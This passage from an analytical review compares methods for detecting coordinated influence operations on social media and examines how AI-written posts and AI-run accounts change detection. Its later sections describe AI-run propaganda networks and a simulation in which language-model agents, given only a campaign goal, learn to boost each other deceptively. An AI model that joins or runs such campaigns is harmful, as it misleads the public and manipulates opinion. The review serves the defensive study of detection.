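An algorithm could do well on this data partly by separating accounts with long records from accounts with short ones. Seckin and colleagues warn about this mismatch and suggest selecting accounts whose periods of activity match.

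The labels are also an imperfect measure of coordination, because they record which accounts Twitter linked to an operation. A popular hashtag such as #crypto may bring in spammers who coordinate with each other but have nothing to do with the operation. The dataset labels them as controls, so correctly detecting them counts as a false positive. Operations that used few hashtags may have poor controls, and a hijacked account's history may include years of posts by its real owner.

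### A model that uses timing and several kinds of content

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, compared 20 methods on all 26 operations. Their own method builds a separate network, or layer, for each of four kinds of activity: hashtags, retweets, mentions and links. Within a layer, the weight of the link between two accounts is

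*w* = Σ e^(−*β*Δ*t*)/(*n* − 1)

Here Δ*t* is the time between one account's use of an item and the other's next use of it, and *n* is the number of accounts that used the item. The sum covers every such gap for every item both accounts used. The setting *β* controls how quickly a shared action loses importance as the gap grows.

Suppose *β* is 0.5 per minute and two accounts use the same hashtag two minutes apart. If 11 accounts used the hashtag in total, this adds 0.37/10, or 0.037, to the weight. If only these two accounts used it, it adds 0.37. If they used it 20 minutes apart, it adds almost nothing in either case.

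To choose *β* for a layer, Iannucci and colleagues try values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, cluster the network each time with the Leiden method, and keep the value that gives the highest ordinary modularity. They then cluster all four layers together with a version of it designed for layered networks.

Choosing *β* this way needs no labels, which helps when an operation is new. But raising *β* weakens most links and makes the network effectively sparser, and sparse networks can have high modularity by chance. The method may therefore choose the time scale that splits the network most cleanly, even if it doesn't match the operation's actual rhythm. The method worked almost perfectly in simulations with six coordinated accounts and 40 ordinary ones, but the ordinary accounts posted at random times, unlike real people.

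### What the rankings measure

Iannucci and colleagues ranked the methods on each operation, with 1 as the best, then averaged the ranks. This table shows six of the 20 methods.

| Links between accounts | How the method groups accounts | Average rank, weighted precision | Average rank, all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-aware, four layers | Leiden | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Same mention within five minutes | Louvain | 3.38 | 4.74 |
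| Same hashtag within five minutes | Louvain | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| Time-aware, retweets only | Leiden | 5.85 | 5.67 |
| Same hashtag sequence in a day | One list | 13.35 | 12.94 |
| Same retweets in a week | One list | 15.35 | 15.04 |

Plain co-retweeting came last, which at first sight looks like strong evidence for using timing. The results also seem to favor modularity, since the top 11 methods by weighted precision all used Louvain or Leiden, which both search for partitions with high modularity.

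However, the ranking can't isolate either cause because the methods differ in too many ways. Iannucci and colleagues' version of the co-retweet method removes links with two successive filters and puts every remaining account in one list. It found nothing in the Iranian campaigns, perhaps because the filters were too strict or the accounts rarely retweeted the same posts. Nobody clustered the unfiltered co-retweet network with Louvain for comparison.

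Weighted precision also favours methods that produce many clusters. It is the average precision of the clusters that contain the operation's accounts, weighted by how many of those accounts each one contains and excluding clusters with a single account. If a method puts two of an operation's 100 accounts in a cluster by themselves and leaves the other 98 as single accounts, its weighted precision is the maximum of 1, although an analyst would see only 2% of the operation. This is a serious weakness in the measure on which the four-layer model came first. Iannucci and colleagues report that the model's best clusters had high precision but low recall.

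F1 of the best-matching cluster, which they call F1*, does penalise missing accounts. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correctly flagged accounts/(flagged accounts + labelled accounts)

F1* is the highest F1 score among all the clusters. Suppose an operation has 100 labelled accounts. One cluster has 80 accounts, 60 of them labelled, so its F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. Another has 40 accounts, all labelled, and an F1 of 80/140, or 0.57. F1* is therefore 0.67, but identifying the cluster with that score requires the labels. An analyst with a few hundred clusters and no labels wouldn't know which one to open, so F1* measures how well the best cluster matches the operation but not whether anyone would find it.

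F1* also depends heavily on how common the operation's accounts are in the dataset. Putting all 610 accounts in the Egypt and Emirates dataset into one cluster would score 0.56, while doing the same with the Qatar dataset would score 0.003. A score of 0.5 is therefore worse than this trivial baseline in the first dataset but much better than it in the second.

Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like Barber's score, places every account in some community and can't tell harmful coordination from a grassroots campaign.

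### A test with a chance baseline close to Barber's

In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) used a baseline much closer to Barber's. They shuffled each account-content network 1,000 times while preserving every account's activity and every item's popularity, then kept only the links between accounts that were stronger than expected from the shuffled networks.

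They did this because an earlier way of combining several kinds of similarity had linked too many accounts. It linked any two accounts that were similar in at least one respect, which connected at least 60% of all possible pairs in every dataset. When links are that common, you can infer little about an account from its being well connected.

After filtering, each account received a score equal to the largest number of indicators linking it to any one other account. The five standard indicators were shared hashtags, shared URLs, retweets of the same posts, retweets of the same users, and posting in the same half-hours. An account that had significant links to the same partner through hashtags, URLs and timing would score 3.

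The results were weak. Pote and colleagues measured them with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen operation account scores higher than a randomly chosen control account, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC across the 26 operations was 0.56, rising to 0.64 when they added data about which app had sent each post. With the app data included, operation accounts scored significantly higher than controls in 16 of the 26 operations.

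This study is the most relevant of the three to Barber's null model, and its results are the least encouraging. It shows that correcting for activity and popularity doesn't by itself make operation accounts stand out from people who use the same hashtags. But it doesn't test Barber's clusters. An account in a group of fifty that all share the same obscure links may score only 1 in this study, the same as an account with one significant connection to one other person. Barber's score would increase with the group's size and density.

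### How strong a signal has to be

Some operations may be too small or too loosely coordinated for any method to find. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, by three of the four researchers who developed the time-aware model, works out where that limit lies.

The method first scores every pair of accounts. For each item that both accounts acted on, it measures the average time from one account's action to the other's next action. It then randomises the timings 100 times and counts how often the randomised gap is at least as short as the real one. This gives a *p*-value for each shared item, and Fisher's method, a standard formula, combines these into one *p*-value for the pair. The pair's score is −ln *p* − 1.

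Two accounts that act independently score 0 on average if the randomisation is realistic. A pair with a *p*-value of 0.5 scores −0.3, and one with a *p*-value of 0.05 scores 2.0. Pairs with no shared items score 0.

The scores go into a table that lists every account along both the rows and the columns. If *k* of the *n* accounts coordinate and are listed next to each other, their scores form a *k*-by-*k* block of raised values, which statisticians call a planted block. Its average score, *μ*, is the strength of the signal. Real tables don't list the coordinated accounts together, so the problem is to tell whether a block exists without knowing which accounts belong to it.

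There are three regimes. Detection is impossible when *μ* is below the smaller of

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*)/(*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n*/*k*²

It is easy when *μ* is at or above the smaller of

√*n*/(*k* − 1) and √(2*n*(*n* − 1))/(*k*(*k* − 1))

Anything in between is hard. The two expressions for the easy regime correspond to two fast tests. One uses the table's largest eigenvalue, which rises when a set of accounts all have high scores with each other. The other adds up all the scores, which works for large groups because they raise the total.

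"Impossible" here means that every test has a false alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at least 0.34. If coordination and its absence are equally likely, every test is wrong at least 17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For small groups, "hard" means that neither fast test works, although searching every possible group might. That search isn't practical, since there are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose fifty accounts from 10,000.

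The formulas give these approximate thresholds for a dataset of 10,000 accounts:

| Coordinated accounts | Impossible below | Easy from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.95 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The fifty tax accounts would be easy to detect if their pairs typically had *p*-values just under 0.05. No single pair would look remarkable, but there are 1,225 pairs. Five accounts would need an average score of 25, above the study's maximum of 20 for any pair. The formulas are least accurate for groups this small, but the gap is so large that the conclusion probably holds. With 500 accounts, the hard regime almost disappears.

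Combining different kinds of activity should help. If a group coordinates equally strongly in four independent ways, and every pair of accounts can be tested in all four, the thresholds halve. The gain was smaller in the real operations. The data covered seven kinds of activity, but a typical pair had shared items in only one or two of them, and different parts of an operation tended to coordinate in different ways. Every operation that was easy to detect on the pooled data was already easy to detect from one kind of activity alone.

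### Four definitions of chance

A pair's score depends on how the researchers randomise the times. They tried four null models on each of 199 layers. A layer is one kind of activity in one operation, or all kinds pooled. The last column of the table gives the median F1 of their main recovery method across the layers with a single kind of activity.

| Null model | What it keeps from the real data | Layers rated easy | Median F1 |
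|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | The period in which anyone did this kind of activity | 84% | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | Each account's own active period | 81% | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | The date of each action and the account's usual hours | 54% | 0.24 |
| Item-virality | The times at which people shared each item | 36% | 0.18 |

If fifty football supporters share news of a transfer within an hour of the announcement, they look highly synchronised under the two uniform models, which spread their posts over months or years. The same fifty posts look ordinary under the item-virality model, in which people are more likely to share the news when everyone else does.

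The item-virality model can also hide real coordination. When only two accounts in the dataset shared a link, and each shared it once, the model can draw only from those two posting times. The randomised gap is then either zero or equal to the real gap, never longer, so the *p*-value is 1 even if the accounts posted one second apart. Many links and posts in these datasets have exactly two sharers, and the model detected no signal in half of the layers.

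So an operation can go from easy to impossible to detect even if its accounts behave the same way. The regimes are also hard to use in a live investigation, because the researchers calculated *μ* by averaging the scores of the labelled accounts, and nobody has those labels for a new operation. An investigator could still use the formulas before starting, to check whether a group of a given size could plausibly be detected in a dataset of a given size.

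### Recovering the accounts

The study's main recovery method, the spectral method, uses the eigenvector for the table's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector gives each account a number reflecting how strongly it belongs to the most prominent block, and the method returns the accounts with the highest numbers.

It did best on reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model, with a median F1 of 0.62. Of the 20 methods Iannucci and colleagues had tested, synchronised hashtags had the highest median, 0.39. Their time-aware model scored 0.34 when it used only retweets.

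This comparison has a large caveat, because the spectral method needs the number of accounts to return as an input, and the researchers gave it the true number of labelled accounts in each layer. A real investigator wouldn't know whether to stop after 30 accounts or 3,000. The labels also helped the older methods, because F1* uses them to pick the best cluster, but they helped in a different way, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Even with the correct number, an F1 of 0.62 leaves many mistakes. If every labelled account appeared in the layer, 38 of every 100 flagged accounts would be controls.

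The regimes predicted success fairly well. The spectral method's median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 in layers rated easy, depending on the null model, and never above 0.04 in layers rated hard or impossible. Part of this agreement follows from the method, since the researchers used the labelled accounts' scores to assign the regimes.

Another odd result is that the uniform null models, the crudest ones, recovered the operations best. They don't account for daily routines or breaking news, and they made control accounts look more synchronised than independent accounts should. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* attributes their success partly to how the benchmark was built.

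For example, suppose two operation accounts each have a 1,000-day history and share the same link an hour apart. If each had posted it at a random moment in those 1,000 days, the chance of a gap that short would be about 1 in 12,000. If two control accounts did the same thing but the dataset covered only one day of their activity, the chance would be about 1 in 12. The operation accounts would look far more suspicious because the dataset contains more of their history.

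The reported scores therefore probably overstate how well these methods would work on a platform, where ordinary accounts have long histories too. Twitter's detection methods may also have made the task easier, because operations that evaded them would be missing from the labels.

### Dense groups that aren't the operation

In 181 to 192 of the 199 layers, depending on the null model, one of the researchers' search methods found a group of accounts significantly denser than chance would produce. The method starts with every account and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least, without using the operation's size. The researchers estimated what chance would produce by running the same search on shuffled scores.

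Another test was whether each group contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection of the same size would. This is an easy test, but the groups passed it in only 84 to 143 layers. Under the uniform-modality model, six layers were in the impossible regime. The search found a significantly dense group in each of the six, but none of these groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would.

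The clearest example is the pooled data, which combined every kind of activity. Most operations in it counted as easy to detect, yet the accounts that the spectral method returned had a median precision of only 0.04 to 0.22, so at least 78 of every 100 were typically controls. The returned groups were also more synchronised than the operations, with average scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high, so an analyst who chose the most synchronised group would usually have investigated the wrong accounts.

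Some of those people may have been coordinating, whether as spammers, fans organising around a hashtag, or members of an operation that Twitter never found. We can't tell from the labels, so 0.04 to 0.22 is the precision for finding one particular operation, and the precision for finding coordination of any kind could be higher. The 0.04 to 0.22 range is the relevant one for an investigator who wants to attribute a cluster to a known operator.

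The calculation behind the regimes assumes a single coordinated group, with all other accounts acting independently. The dense groups of control accounts show that this assumption fails in real data. The calculation also treats the scores of different pairs as independent, although the scores of two pairs that have an account in common often rise and fall together.

### Consequences for Barber's score

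The benchmark's finding about density applies most directly to bipartite modularity. Significantly dense groups appeared in at least nine out of ten layers, so a Barber score higher than those of randomised networks would probably be weak evidence that an operation is present.

The F1 of 0.62 comes from timing, which Barber's table leaves out, so it doesn't imply that Barber's score would also do poorly. Given that two accounts shared the same items, the study tests only whether they did so unusually close together in time. An operator who spreads fifty posts over a week could defeat that test without changing the account-content table. Equally, Barber's score would miss accounts that share the same popular news as everyone else but always within seconds of each other.

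The exact thresholds also don't apply, because they describe a table of scores between pairs of accounts. Small groups are still difficult to detect, and the resolution limit of Barber's modularity may make this worse. The third Russian dataset, for example, has only five operation accounts. Seckin and colleagues chose its 780 controls because they used the operation's hashtags, so the five accounts can't be isolated from the controls in a hashtag network, and the highest-scoring partition could absorb them into a larger community.

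The short records of control accounts would distort a test of Barber's score in a different way. In the earlier example of a topic with 25 items, suppose one item appears each day. Any two supporters who each share 20 of the items will have 16 in common on average. If the dataset records only one random day for each supporter, two supporters will have about 0.03 items in common on average, because their recorded days seldom match. Each supporter has at most one edge, so the highest-scoring partition would split the supporters into as many as 25 tiny clusters, one for each item.

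An operation with the same habits as the supporters but a complete record would remain one large, dense cluster. Barber's score would then seem to separate the two groups perfectly, even though they differed only in how much of their activity the dataset contained. The actual controls have about 40 posts each, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour the method.

The datasets are public, so researchers could run a fairer test. They would cut the operation accounts' histories to the same dates and 100-post limit as the controls, build a separate table for each kind of content, and maximise Barber's score on each table. Someone who couldn't see the labels would then choose which clusters to investigate, and the researchers would count the operation accounts and controls in those clusters.

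## What changes when AI writes the posts and runs the accounts?

The 26 labelled operations predate ChatGPT. Their operators had to write their own material or copy it, and most of the methods tested on these operations look for the resulting repetition. A language model can word every post differently and give each account its own voice. Investigators have since documented several networks that use AI, finding some through shared content and others through the operators' mistakes.

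### Networks exposed by mistakes

In 2023 ChatGPT often refused requests using the phrase "as an AI language model", and careless operators let their accounts post these refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it since October 2022. They checked 100 by hand and judged 76 to be probably people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output. Some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets but took all their articles from established media. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites. Yang and Menczer named this network fox8 after one of the sites.

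Shared content therefore helped, but only after a slip had narrowed the search. Links to the three sites appeared in about 3% of the network's posts. The accounts would probably form one dense cluster in a table with websites as its content items. But Yang and Menczer used the same links to decide which accounts belonged to fox8, so the cluster would be little evidence of how well co-sharing would have found the network on its own.

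The replies are better evidence because they weren't used in that decision. One fox8 account had replied to another in 0.2% of possible pairs, compared with 0.016% among the other 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase. Many of those other accounts belonged to people interested in AI, so the comparison partly accounts for shared interest.

Alethea, a company that sells software for tracking online threats, reports finding a later network of at least 400 fake pro-Trump profiles on X. The accounts generated posts from a range of partisan sources. When those sources disagreed about the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts made contradictory claims and began arguing with each other. Alethea says this made the network easier to identify and map. But the disagreement might also have made the network harder to find with Barber's score, because accounts that draw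 on opposing sources share different items and can end up in different clusters, as the Internet Research Agency's accounts did.

### Networks found through shared content

Shared content played a much larger part on TikTok. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) examined 1.35 million videos about the US election that 362,000 users posted between August and October 2024. For several kinds of content, they built a network linking accounts to content, gave rare items more weight, projected the network onto accounts and kept the most central accounts.

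With ordered sequences of hashtags as items, the August data produced a group of 68 accounts that all shared identical sequences. Their usernames all began with the name of the same presidential candidate. More than a third of their videos had AI-generated voices, of nine kinds. The AI narration varied, but the accounts reused the hashtags and much of the footage, so exact matching still found them.

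Speech matching revealed a different group in September, in which 42 accounts posted identical audio at the same second with different pictures. Luceri and colleagues compared 426 of these clips with 3,268 verified recordings of the candidate they featured, and concluded that many of the clips were synthetic imitations.

The accounts detected depended heavily on the choice of content item. Shared links, posting times, speech and video each led to accounts promoting one candidate, but the four sets of accounts overlapped very little, so a single table would have shown only part of the campaign. Other items mostly picked up ordinary users. People who made video replies to the same users were partisans arguing with opponents, and people who posted similar comments had watched the same videos.

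Two annotators judged the clusters by inspection and had no labels to check against, so the number of coordinated accounts the study missed is unknown. Some of the groups it found had nothing to do with influencing the election. For example, the accounts grouped by synchronised posting included people selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise.

AI can also be a minor part of a network found through shared content. Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations*, used an account-link network to identify 34 suspicious accounts on X in May 2024. Fifteen had the same misspelled sentence in their profiles, but only four shared AI-generated images.

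AI has a much larger role in some of the networks documented in 2026. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that post divisive videos about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The videos use the faces of real influencers, with redrawn lips and AI voices reading scripts that AI often wrote. Between 7 August and the report's publication on 12 November, the accounts posted 3,201 videos and received 22.1 million views. That averages about 11 videos per account over 14 weeks, so an investigator who excluded accounts with few posts before looking for clusters might remove many of them.

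Real people can also deliver AI-written material. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports on a business whose "ghost creators" reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. AI wrote the scripts, but paid actors performed them. Matching the speech in these videos would probably produce a cluster.

The evidence about AI-run accounts in the 2026 US midterm elections is less specific. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) describes accounts that Graphika, a firm that tracks online networks, linked to a long-running Chinese influence campaign. Graphika based this link on similarities to the campaign's earlier tactics and on accounts with a history of taking part in it. For instance, one account appeared to replace another that had been removed. Tang doesn't report that these accounts used AI.

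Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, cites people familiar with US intelligence who said all three countries were using AI in disinformation efforts before the vote. Most of the detailed examples concern other targets. Anthropic had found Russian and Iranian actors using its model Claude to build networks of fake profiles, and OpenAI had found a Russian operation using ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank aimed at Latin America. Drozdiak adds that it wasn't clear whether anyone was using these tactics against the midterms.

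We also can't tell from these cases how much AI-run networks change people's minds. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

### Matching posts by meaning

If an investigator counts posts as the same item only when their text is identical, accounts in a campaign that rewords every post will have no items in common. Grouping posts by meaning can restore the missing links between accounts, but it also links people who merely agree.

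Suppose accounts A, B and C are run by AI and oppose a tax, D belongs to an ordinary person who opposes the same tax, and E and F belong to football supporters. Each account writes two posts, and no two posts have the same wording.

| Account | Items with exact matching | Items after grouping by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A (AI-run) | Post 1, post 2 | "Tax closes shops", "Tax raises rents" |
| B (AI-run) | Post 3, post 4 | "Tax closes shops", "Tax raises rents" |
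| C (AI-run) | Post 5, post 6 | "Tax closes shops", "Tax raises rents" |
| D (opposes the tax) | Post 7, post 8 | "Tax closes shops", "Tax raises rents" |
| E (football supporter) | Post 9, post 10 | "Striker cost too much", "Defence is weak" |
| F (football supporter) | Post 11, post 12 | "Striker cost too much", "Defence is weak" |

With exact matching, only one account shares each post, so the table connects no two accounts. The highest-scoring partition puts each account in a cluster with its own two posts. Grouping the posts by meaning instead produces two clusters, one about the tax and one about football. The three AI-run accounts are now in the same cluster, but D is also in it.

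Barber's score, *Q*, would mislead an investigator here, because the table with the higher score hides the campaign. With exact matching, *Q* is 0.83 because the network consists of six small fragments with no edges between them. After grouping, *Q* falls to 0.44, even though the clusters are much more informative.

Researchers usually compare meanings by running each post through a sentence-embedding model, which turns the text into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity between two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ. The investigator then chooses how similar two posts must be to count as a match. A lower threshold catches looser paraphrases, but also more people who independently hold the same opinion.

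Researchers have chosen very different thresholds for linking accounts. Luceri and colleagues linked two TikTok accounts by speech only if they had posted clips with a similarity of exactly 1 in the same second at least twice. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) compared posts made within a day of each other and required an average similarity of at least 0.95. The TikTok rule would rarely link unrelated people, but it would miss almost any paraphrase.

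Barber's score needs a table of distinct items, but similarity only relates pairs of posts, so the investigator must also group the posts into items. With a threshold of 0.85, one post can match a second and the second can match a third, even though the similarity between the first and third is only 0.45. If the investigator puts every chain of matching posts into a single item, a busy topic may become one item that covers many different claims. Researchers often avoid this problem by linking accounts directly when their posts match, but then they have no account-content table to score.

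### AI-written campaigns in real Telegram data

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added AI-written campaigns to real Telegram data to measure how well different kinds of matching work. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers and often forward one another's messages, so the study treated channels as the accounts. The data contained 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, on subjects including the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

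Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested 20 kinds of campaign and generated each one three times. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote for each channel in the style of a real one, producing ten ordinary posts a day about the news and either one or four posts pushing a fictional claim. They never posted any of this material on Telegram. They knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign, so they avoided the incomplete labels that affect data from platforms.

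They tested five families of detector, which looked for:

- identical text posted within an hour
- the same link posted within an hour
- posts in the same two-minute windows more often than the channels' activity would predict
- similar wording within six hours
- similar meaning within six hours, with a similarity of at least 0.85.

The detectors that match messages measure the tie between two channels as

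*w* = *c*/√(*n*₁*n*₂)

where *c* is the number of matching pairs of messages and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of original posts by each channel. Two channels with 100 and 400 posts and 20 matching pairs would have a tie of 20/200, or 0.1. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without the division, large news channels ranked above the campaigns, because they inevitably publish many similar posts about the same events.

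The table shows the AUC for seven of the campaigns, each with ten channels. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The last column gives the share of campaign channels among the ten that scored highest on similar meaning.

| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Precision in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
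| Paraphrased | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, half in English | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate voices, during the June 2025 war | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrased, vague claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Separate voices, vague claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

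All the campaigns below the top row spread their posts over six hours, and all but the last two published four campaign posts a day. Detection by identical text, links or timing worked only when the campaign left that particular trace. Some AUCs are below 0.5, probably because real channels sometimes post identical text or publish at the same moment, which ranks them above campaign channels that don't.

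Matching by meaning had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign that posted four times a day, including those in two languages, so rewording alone didn't hide a busy campaign among real channels. But this result depends on what the real channels were posting. The campaigns repeated invented claims that no real channel was making, whereas a campaign that pushed a popular opinion would have many more genuine posts to blend into.

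For the quiet campaigns, the AUC was fairly high, but precision among the ten highest-scoring channels was low. An AUC of 0.94 means that a typical campaign channel ranked above about 94% of the 195 real ones. The other 6% is about 12 channels, enough to fill the top ten. With an AUC of 0.87, about 25 real channels would rank above a typical campaign channel. An analyst who looked at the top ten would therefore find at most one campaign channel.

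TeleTwin didn't test Barber's score. TeleTwin's ties adjust for how active each channel is but not for how popular a story is, so when two channels repeat the same agency report, the match counts in full. Barber's null model would give that report less weight if many channels carried it. We don't know whether that adjustment would be enough to bring the quiet campaigns to the top.

### Whose channels the detector wrongly flagged

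Antonakaki and Ioannidis also examined which real channels a detector would wrongly flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 80% of the campaign. Matching by meaning flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for campaigns that posted four times a day, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign with separate voices, or about 32 real channels for every eight campaign channels. The errors were unevenly distributed.

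| Perspective of the real channels | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The channels most at risk were those that closely resembled one another, such as outlets aligned with the same state and aggregators that relay the same news agencies. Some of these channels may well coordinate, since they were known only to be outside the study's own campaigns.

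Matching by wording produced even more uneven errors. During the June war, it wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), although matching by meaning had flagged none of them in the quiet campaign. The rate for Palestinian or Arab channels was again low, at 8%. With only eight Israeli channels, the rates could easily change in a larger sample. Still, a single overall error rate can hide a much higher one for a particular community, so investigators would need to measure errors separately for each community, with the detector and period they intend to use.

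### When the background is also AI-written

Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test inside a simulation of Telegram, the "digital twin" that gives TeleTwin its name. A language model wrote the posts for 100 simulated channels, each based on a real channel's earlier posts, while 20 official and state media channels replayed their real messages. The simulated channels reacted to the news and to each other. The researchers then added campaign channels.

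None of the detectors reliably identified the campaign. Across six runs, matching by meaning had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels. The detectors based on identical text, links and timing did no better than chance.

The main reason was that the simulated channels resembled one another far more than real channels do. With no campaign present, the median score for similar meaning was 0.14 among the real channels and 6.1 among their simulated versions, about 40 times as high. One model was writing for all the channels in response to the same news, so the whole background looked like a campaign.

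Campaign channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, about 45 a day instead of ten, which diluted their scores. The study can't completely separate the two effects. But dilution can't explain the 40-fold difference, because that difference comes from channels outside the campaign.

The experiment shows that similar meaning is useful evidence of coordination only if ordinary accounts differ enough from each other. An investigator can measure how much they differ, using accounts outside the suspected campaign, before relying on that evidence. The experiment doesn't show that detection will fail on real platforms as more people use AI to write. Real users choose different models, give them different instructions and edit the results. The simulated channels also posted about the wars roughly twice as often as the real ones did, which would make them more alike.

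A detector that matches posts by meaning can also mistake people a campaign has persuaded for accounts that belong to it. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis let some ordinary channels in their simulation see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them restated its claims in their own words, and the detector wrongly flagged several of those. None restated the claims when they couldn't see the posts.

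### Coordination without central direction

AI-run accounts may also work out for themselves how to support each other. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, but nobody told them which tactics to use.

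Orlando and colleagues compared three settings, running each one three times, with 50 rounds per run. In the first, they gave each campaign agent only the goal. In the second, they also told it which agents were its teammates. In the third, the agents pooled their suggestions every five rounds, and a separate agent turned them into a shared strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
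|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that were of each other | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Similarity in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity in the text of their own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Mutual reposting rose about as much when the agents were told who their teammates were as when they could agree on a strategy. Some agents picked up familiar campaign tactics by watching what worked. They explained that they were repeating a message because it had already done well, or reposting a teammate to show support.

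The goal-only setting is more important for detection. Orlando and colleagues measured similarity in reposts with an account-content network, and found that campaign agents who didn't know about each other were already two and a half times as similar as ordinary agents. So a common goal was enough to produce much of the pattern an investigator would look for. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because half of the ordinary agents opposed the candidate and would repost different things. Comparing the campaign agents with the 20 ordinary agents who supported the candidate would be a fairer test.

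These results make it less clear what "coordinated" means. If it means acting under a common plan, the agents in all three settings were coordinated, because someone had given them the same goal. But the plan didn't include the tactics, so an operator could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the accounts to repost each other. The evidence of a plan would be in the agents' instructions, and in the goal-only setting a search for messages between the accounts would find nothing.

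Agents with different owners are a harder case because they may behave alike if they run on the same model or read the same feed, even when their owners don't know of each other. The ordinary channels in TeleTwin's simulated background show this effect, as they produced very similar posts without a common goal. A common model is therefore another possible cause of a cluster of AI-run accounts, alongside a common plan and a shared interest.

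Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how AI-run accounts could affect detection. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for coordinated puppet accounts there using four signals: unusual traffic, bursts of activity, duplicated content and synchronised posting. They flagged 66.1% of the agents on at least one signal. Yet 93.5% of posts received no reply, so there was little sign of agents working together in public.

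The same operator may well have controlled some of the flagged agents. But agents that run similar software could also post at the same time or produce duplicate text without a common plan. Signals that researchers developed for human users may therefore flag much of an AI population. To judge a cluster of AI-run accounts, an investigator would want to compare it with unrelated AI-run accounts as well as with ordinary people.

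### Detecting AI authorship

An investigator can't tell from a cluster in an account-content network whether AI is involved. Fifty AI-run accounts get the same score as fifty accounts run by paid employees if both groups share the same links. To find out whether AI is involved, the investigator has to examine the accounts or their posts separately.

The detectors available in 2023 did badly on fox8. Botometer, a widely used tool that scores accounts on more than 1,000 features, rated almost all the fox8 accounts as human. Yang and Menczer then averaged the scores that OpenAI's text detector gave each account's posts, and flagged accounts whose average passed a threshold. This achieved an F1 of 0.84 on a test set with equal numbers of fox8 and human accounts. However, the same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and when they inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts,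 only a few looked suspicious. Very short posts caused many of the errors, and even "thank you" and "amen" received fairly high scores.

Reported results are much better for newer account detectors. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile details, posting and reply patterns, the language of the posts and the output of two AI-text detectors. The system was 98.46% accurate on the fox8 dataset and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated AI-run accounts.

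The fox8 figure may be due more to the dataset than to AI. The dataset's human posts date from years before ChatGPT, while its AI-run accounts come from a single network in 2023 that mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so a classifier could separate the two partly by topic or period. The rarity of AI-run accounts would also reduce precision on a real platform. If 1% of accounts were AI-run and the system classified 98.46% of each kind of account correctly, only about 39% of the accounts it flagged would be AI-run.

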